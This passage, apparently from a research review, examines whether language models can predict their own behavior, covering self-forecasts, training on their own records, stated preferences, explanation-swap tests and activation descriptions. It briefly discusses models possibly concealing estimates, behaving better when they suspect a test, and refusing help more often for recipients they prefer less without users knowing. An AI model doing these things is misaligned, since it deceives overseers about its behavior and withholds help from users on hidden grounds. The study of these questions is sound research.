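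A model that answers zero may be concealing a higher estimate. Blandfort and Pawar tried to get around this with a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the model reports only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in. Comparing the counts with and without the sensitive behavior gives an estimated rate without requiring the model to admit to that behavior. On four evaluations with the six smaller models, these estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with actual behavior. Slang and other changes of tone occasionally helped one model, but not the group. These results make concealment less likely as a general explanation but don't rule it out. Refusals are also inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 5 answered one question about its PropensityBench record with reasoning on but refused it with reasoning off.

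Averaging correlations can also hide information when models err in different directions. Some models rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most. A correlation of −0.3 is as informative as one of 0.3 to someone who knows to reverse the forecasts, but the two average to zero. When Blandfort and Pawar learned the direction from other conditions, one sycophancy method improved from 0.23 to 0.35. Most methods got slightly worse overall, because the direction was usually right already and estimating it introduced errors. Scoring recalibrated forecasts with a proper score would handle this problem and the favorable bias, and would show how much information each forecaster has about the rates themselves.

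The models may also have recognized the tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an honest forecast of how it behaves with real users would be scored as wrong. Blandfort and Pawar could not detect this, so all their results are about behavior on public benchmarks.

### Do larger models know themselves better?

On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, self-reports from the three frontier models scored 0.02 higher than those from the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. With the exact items, frontier models scored 0.36 and smaller ones 0.32. Blandfort and Pawar therefore found no clear effect of scale, but could not rule out a modest one. They had hoped before the test to show that any advantage was below 0.05, but the data were too imprecise.

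Across the twelve entries, models that answered more academic questions correctly tended to give more accurate self-reports, with a correlation of 0.48. That could easily be chance with so few models, three of which appear twice. When seeing the exact items improved frontier models' predictions about themselves, it generally improved their predictions about AI in general too. Reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score by 0.06 for questions about itself and by 0.26 for questions about AI in general. With reasoning, the model judged better what the items would lead an assistant to do, but it showed no sign of better access to its own habits.

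### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know their own rates, developers could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how often those models answered "yes" to various kinds of question, then tested whether they could predict their own acquiescence gap. This gap is how much more often a model affirms a behavior when the question is worded so that affirming it means answering "yes" rather than "no". The gap varies widely between models, so general knowledge of AI is little help in predicting it.

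Training a model on a record of its old behavior changes the model, so it may behave differently by the end of the training. A forecast that perfectly matches the record can therefore be wrong about the trained model. The table shows correlations on 40 categories of question left out of the training.

| Model | Before training, with own behavior | After training, with new behavior | After training, with old behavior | Average change in the gap |
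|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models improved. Qwen's forecasts fit its old behavior better than its new behavior, as expected if it had memorized an outdated record. The paper says the same of Llama, whose behavior changed most, but in the published figures Llama's forecasts fit its new behavior better. Either the labels for Llama are reversed or the memorization explanation does not apply to it.

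A researcher could measure the trained model's behavior and train the original model again on the new record, but the resulting model might behave differently again. The process ends only at a fixed point, where training on a model's record produces a model with that same record, and Gemma came close to one after one round.

Training can also make a model's behavior more typical, and so easier for everyone to predict. After training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior on DiscrimEval rose by 0.41, but the correlation for forecasts based on other models' behavior also rose, by 0.12. Blandfort and Pawar count only the difference, 0.29, as self-specific. For the other three models, the difference was between 0.06 and 0.14. Subtracting correlations is a crude correction, but without it a researcher might mistake more typical behavior for better self-knowledge. The training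 brought no consistent improvement on other evaluations.

Training models to predict single answers, as Binder and colleagues did, had even less effect on their knowledge of rates. It raised Llama's accuracy on single answers from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior across evaluations only went from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes something about its next answer whenever it reads a prompt, and training only has to teach it to report this. A rate across many prompts is not present in any single computation, so the model has to memorize it. If so, a model should do better when it predicts each item separately than when it estimates the overall rate from all the items at once. They propose this experiment but have not run it.

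### When stated preferences predict behavior

Other research has found much closer agreement between what models say and what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) showed five frontier models all 2,556 pairs of 72 potential donation recipients and asked which recipient they preferred in each pair. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models for advice and help involving the same recipients, without telling the models to act on their preferences.

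| Behavior | Rank correlation with stated preference |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients to support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Willingness to give advice rather than refuse | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions that earn money for the recipient | −0.24 to 0.64 |

The advice correlations are so high partly because asking a model which of two charities it prefers is almost the same as asking it which one a user should support. The refusals are more interesting, because models refused more often when they preferred the recipients less, and users would have no way of knowing this.

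The agreement mostly disappeared when the behavior was less like the question. Two models answered reading questions more accurately for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred, and another model tended the other way. Slama and colleagues found no effect on web research and computer security tasks, though they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports a gap between preferences and behavior in seven newer models, even though a simple ranking predicted 94 percent of their stated choices.

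These results don't conflict with *Strangers to Themselves*, because Slama and colleagues did not compare the models with outsiders. If most models prefer the same charities, one model's preferences would predict another model's advice almost as well as that other model's own preferences would. They could test this by correlating each model's advice with the other four models' stated preferences.

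Their use of separate conversations was important, as Kocielnik, Han and colleagues showed with eleven models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026). They asked about a model's intentions before a task, either in the same conversation or in a different one, and varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt. For sycophancy, the correlation between stated intention and behavior was 0.47 in the same conversation and −0.07 in separate ones. The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behavior it was supposed to predict. For honesty, measured by how models expressed and revised their confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

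This agreement is about how one model varies between settings, but a developer choosing between models needs self-reports that show which model is more cautious or more talkative. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-descriptions with people's ratings of their responses. The average correlation across five traits was 0.09. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although the interval included zero. It was −0.14 for guardedness, the trait on which human raters were most consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

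## Do a model's explanations of itself help others predict it?

A developer who asks a model why it gave an answer usually wants to know how it will answer similar questions. One indirect test for privileged information is therefore to give the model's explanation to an outside forecaster and see whether the forecaster's predictions improve. An improvement alone doesn't show that the model has privileged information, because someone else's explanation of the same answer might have helped as much. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s with people's explanations of their own behavior.

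### Observers who guess as well as the subject

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people usually explain their own behavior by judging which causes are plausible, as anyone else could, rather than by remembering how they decided. In one experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the related answers (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 percent. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

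The researchers then described the experiment to people who had not taken part and asked them how likely each word pair was to affect each answer. Their guesses correlated positively with the students' reports, but both the guesses and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the real effects.

The same paper reports an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during the interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and reported how each fact had influenced their ratings. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments.

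| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The observers were as accurate as the readers for intelligence, with a correlation of 0.98, and about as inaccurate for the other ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have just a general description of the situation.

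Each correlation covers only five facts, so the values are imprecise. The study also compared group averages, because each reader saw only one version of the file and a fact's effect on an individual reader couldn't be measured. For intelligence, readers could have had real self-knowledge that the averages didn't show, if different facts influenced different readers and each reader reported this correctly. That would not explain the results for the other three ratings, where correct individual reports would have produced correct averages. Individual effects are easier to measure in language models, because researchers can run the same model with and without a fact.

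*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) analyzed experiments in which researchers secretly switched what people had chosen and then asked them to explain the choice. The reasons people gave for choices they had not made differed very little from their reasons for real ones.

### Swapping the explanation

With language models, the test works as follows:

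1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An outside forecaster sees the question and the answer, and predicts how the model will answer a similar question.
3. The forecaster predicts again with the model's explanation.
4. The forecaster predicts again with an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer.

The improvement from step 2 to step 3 measures how much information the explanation adds for this forecaster, including public information the forecaster had overlooked. Only the difference between steps 3 and 4 is evidence of privileged information.

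In the running example, suppose the forecaster has no idea what affects compliance and always says 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.25. Another model's explanation mentions the user's professional reason (feature T), which improves the score to 0.21. The model's own explanation mentions both the reason and its inclination to help with the subject (feature U), which improves the score to 0.17. The self-explanation therefore adds 0.08, but only 0.04 more than the other explanation does. (This ignores what the model's first answer reveals about U.)

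If the forecaster makes the best use of whatever it reads, a positive difference proves that the self-explanation adds information to the other model's explanation. If it added none, a forecaster with both explanations could do no better than one with only the other model's, so a forecaster with only the self-explanation could not score higher. A difference of zero doesn't settle whether the self-explanation adds information, because the two explanations could be equally useful even if one mentions only T and the other only U. A more sensitive test would compare forecasts made from both explanations with forecasts made from two outside models' explanations.

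### Results for 18 models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* ran the test on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon quit, each had two possible answers and came from seven datasets. In most datasets, the similar question was about a real case that differed from the original in at most two features. Five models served as forecasters.

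The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the forecasters' accuracy from 72.5 to about 82 percent, closing 35 percent of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across the 18 models, explanations closed between 11 and 37 percent of this gap.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. This table covers up to three leading models per family.

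| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other families' explanations | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

In every model family, self-explanations improved predictions more than explanations from other families did, though the latter achieved about nine tenths of the gain. The difference is roughly one more correct prediction per hundred.

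One example shows how a model's own explanation can help forecasters more than another model's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee more education and a longer tenure, the two models disagreed. All five forecasters predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

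The outsider in this test is weak, however, because the other model was explaining its own answer and had no records of the model being predicted. The result shows that models weigh facts differently and that their explanations partly reflect this. The paper goes further and concludes that self-explanations contain information "not derivable from a model's input-output behavior". To test that, researchers would have to give an outsider many of the model's past answers and ask it to explain how the model decides. With so few features per case, even a simple regression fitted to those answers might predict the model better than its own explanation does.

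It is also unclear which forecasters the researchers used. According to the main text, they excluded forecasters from both the model's family and the explainer's, but the formula in the appendix excludes only the explainer's. If the formula is right, the two gains come from different sets of forecasters, whose accuracy with explanations ranged from 77 to 84 percent. This would favor Qwen's explanations of itself, because the least accurate forecaster was a Qwen model, and count against Gemini's, because the most accurate was a Gemini model. In some rows the effect could be about as large as the difference between the gains, but it would not push all five rows in the same direction.

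### Models that can reread their reasoning

Many of these models reason in writing before they answer. When such a model explains itself, it can reread that reasoning, which the other models did not have. Its advantage may therefore hold only over outsiders who lack the reasoning text, and a developer who has the text could do without the explanation.

Access to hidden reasoning can't explain the whole advantage of self-explanations. The Gemma models don't produce such reasoning, and their self-explanations still had an advantage, although it fell to 0.8 points (interval 0.1 to 1.4) when the comparison included smaller models. The researchers also swapped explanations between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at different levels of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, self-explanations had an advantage of 3.4 points for Claude and 8.9 for GPT-5.2. With it on, the advantage was between 4.7 and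 6.6 points.

But the researchers randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. When the explanation comes first, the model can read it before answering, so the explanation works like written reasoning, even for Gemma. It could then help a forecaster as a sample of how the model reasons, even if the model knows nothing about its own decisions. Comparing the two orders would show whether the advantage remains when the answer comes first. Another control would be to have a fresh copy of the model write the explanation after seeing only the question and the answer.

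### What else an explanation can carry

Some of an explanation's value comes from correcting the forecaster's habits. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, the five forecasters wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 percent of the time without the explanation and 12 to 20 percent of the time with it. Telling them how often the model changes its answer might have achieved part of this reduction. The two best forecasters gained only about 5 points of accuracy from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Training the forecaster on the model's past behavior before the test would remove most of this habit-correcting effect. Swapping explanations helps too, since both explanations can correct the same habit.

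A model could also appear to know itself well because it writes clearly. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that an explanation's format and level of detail affect how much it helps prediction. But in the exchange between Claude and GPT-5.2, each model's own explanations worked better for predicting that model. This is good evidence that style isn't the main cause, because if GPT-5.2 simply wrote better explanations, they would have helped forecasters predict Claude better than Claude's own did. Researchers could also control for style by having a third model rewrite all explanations in the same format, though this might lose some of their content.

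An explanation can also give away the answer. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that assigns biographies to professions. The researchers chose cases so that half of the classifiers' answers were wrong. On several datasets, the language models still matched more than 70 percent of those answers when they knew only the task and the category names. They were mostly classifying the texts themselves and making some of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

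Replacing the names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents this, but creates a new shortcut. The most helpful "explanation" then revealed only which category each label stood for, not how the classifier decides. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, and testing on many cases the classifier gets wrong, which a forecaster can't predict just by solving the task.

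In the swap test, the forecaster already knows the model's first answer, and both explanations support that answer, so neither can help by revealing it. An explanation can still contain a clue to the next answer, for example if the model writes that it would have decided differently if the patient were older. Researchers can score such a statement as a self-forecast made in words.

### Explaining internal computations

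Li and colleagues trained models to describe a model's internal features and to predict the effects of changing its activations. For example, they ran Qwen3-8B on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether its answer changed and, if so, to what. They then trained a copy of Qwen and another model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict such results from the text and the inserted activations. They repeated the test with Llama as the target, and ran the same comparison for the effect of removing a hint from a question.

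| What the models predict | Model it happens to | Exact predictions by its own copy | Exact predictions by the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Effect of replacing activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model's copy did better than the rival in both tasks, so the result does not depend on one model being better at such predictions in general. Copies trained without the inserted activations still scored 59.9 percent for Qwen and 45.2 percent for Llama, better than rivals that had them. This fits self-simulation and suggests that the copies' advantage is not entirely due to the difficulty of interpreting another model's activations, though that may contribute.

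Closely related models can share the advantage, as Llama-3-8B did when it described Llama-3.1-8B's internal features. When the same test targeted Gemma-2-9B, a version with extra training as an assistant described the original's features better than a copy of the original did, scoring 57 out of 100 compared with 43. Llama-3.1-8B, which is unrelated to Gemma-2-9B, scored 34.

Part of the advantage is that a copy needs fewer examples. With 0.8 percent of the training data on Llama's features, a copy of Llama reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24 to 66 percent of its own. Qwen's final scores were also lower, which suggests that more examples of the same kind would not have been enough for it to catch up.

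A model could also succeed at such tasks by memorizing what training taught it about its behavior. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behavior. A second training objective limited changes to that behavior but didn't prevent them entirely. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation favored the new behavior 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgments and 63 percent for refusals.

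An outsider who had learned only from the training examples would have favored the old behavior, so the model's explanations contained information that those examples lacked. The effect reversed when the researchers dropped the second objective and the behavior changed more. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain its current behavior only if the explanations it was trained on stay mostly true.

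### Descriptions that only repeat the input

A description of a model's activations can be accurate without revealing anything about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025; a different team led by another Li) examined methods in which a second model, the describer, receives a target model's activations and answers questions about them in words. Earlier studies had tested these methods with questions such as which currency a country uses.

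The researchers gave the same questions to a model that saw only the original text. With Llama, it answered 64 percent of them correctly, the same as the better of two description methods. With Ministral, another open model, it answered 68 percent correctly, compared with 61 percent for the better description method. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as accurate as the better method's on most of the questions. A describer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and using its own knowledge.

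To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers trained the target on facts about invented people. The target learned the facts, but neither method answered any question correctly from its activations. When the researchers instead trained only the describer on such facts, it answered 12 to 50 percent of the questions correctly. Those answers could not have come from the target, which knew nothing about these people. Some may have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers and one method was scored as correct if any of its many attempts was right.

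The complete failure with invented people may also have occurred partly because the activations contained little readable information about the attributes. In a related test, a simple probe trained directly on the activations identified only 18 to 38 percent of the attributes.

These findings are compatible with models' advantage in predicting changes to their own activations. In the comparison on real facts, the outsider was a copy of the target that could read the text. It recomputes the activations, so a description of them adds little. In the other study, the outsider was a different model, and the questions were about effects that a reader could not look up.

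Research on the description methods suggests a better test, which uses questions that the describer and the target answer differently when they read the same text. If the describer switches to the target's answer after receiving the target's activations, the activations gave it information about the target that the text did not.
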